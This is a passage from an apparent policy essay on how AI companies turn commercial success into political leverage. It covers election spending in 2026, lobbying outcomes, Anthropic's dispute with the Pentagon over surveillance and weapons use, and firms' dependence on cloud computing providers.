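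AI is most likely to give a firm an advantage over its rivals where firms differ most in how they use it. In Ramp's data, the top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, more than 600 times the median firm's $16.32. But the heavy spenders are mostly in the same few industries, so many of them are probably competing with each other.

### From commercial success to political power

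Parts of the AI industry spent money to gain political influence in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta funded groups of its own, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safety rules. The industry was therefore partly funding opposing sides. These sums are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue, for example, now averages over $100 million a day.

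The money seems to have achieved little. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely as a result. However, it thought that AI hadn't decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress that year, so industry-backed candidates may have lost for unrelated reasons.

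A company that loses at the polls can still get what it wants from the people in office. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which much of the industry had supported. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge such laws in court. He also agreed that month to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. But such influence can disappear with the politician who grants it. Kharazian writes that investors sold SpaceXAI's shares after the Democrats' victory because of Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration.

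A government that depends on a company's AI may find it hard to refuse the company's terms. The clearest test so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to phase them out, and it was still using Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the next day. It depended on Anthropic enough to need a transition but still rejected the company's conditions, partly because other developers had models that were nearly as good. A company with a model that no rival could match would have been in a much stronger position.

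The companies that own the data centres may have more lasting leverage than whoever has the best model. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It also rents computing from SpaceX, a competitor through SpaceXAI, under contracts with a 90-day notice period (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). Anthropic's customers can change models in weeks or months, but Anthropic could not replace that much computing capacity nearly as fast. A government that wanted to restrain the cloud companies would face the same difficulty if its own agencies ran on their servers.
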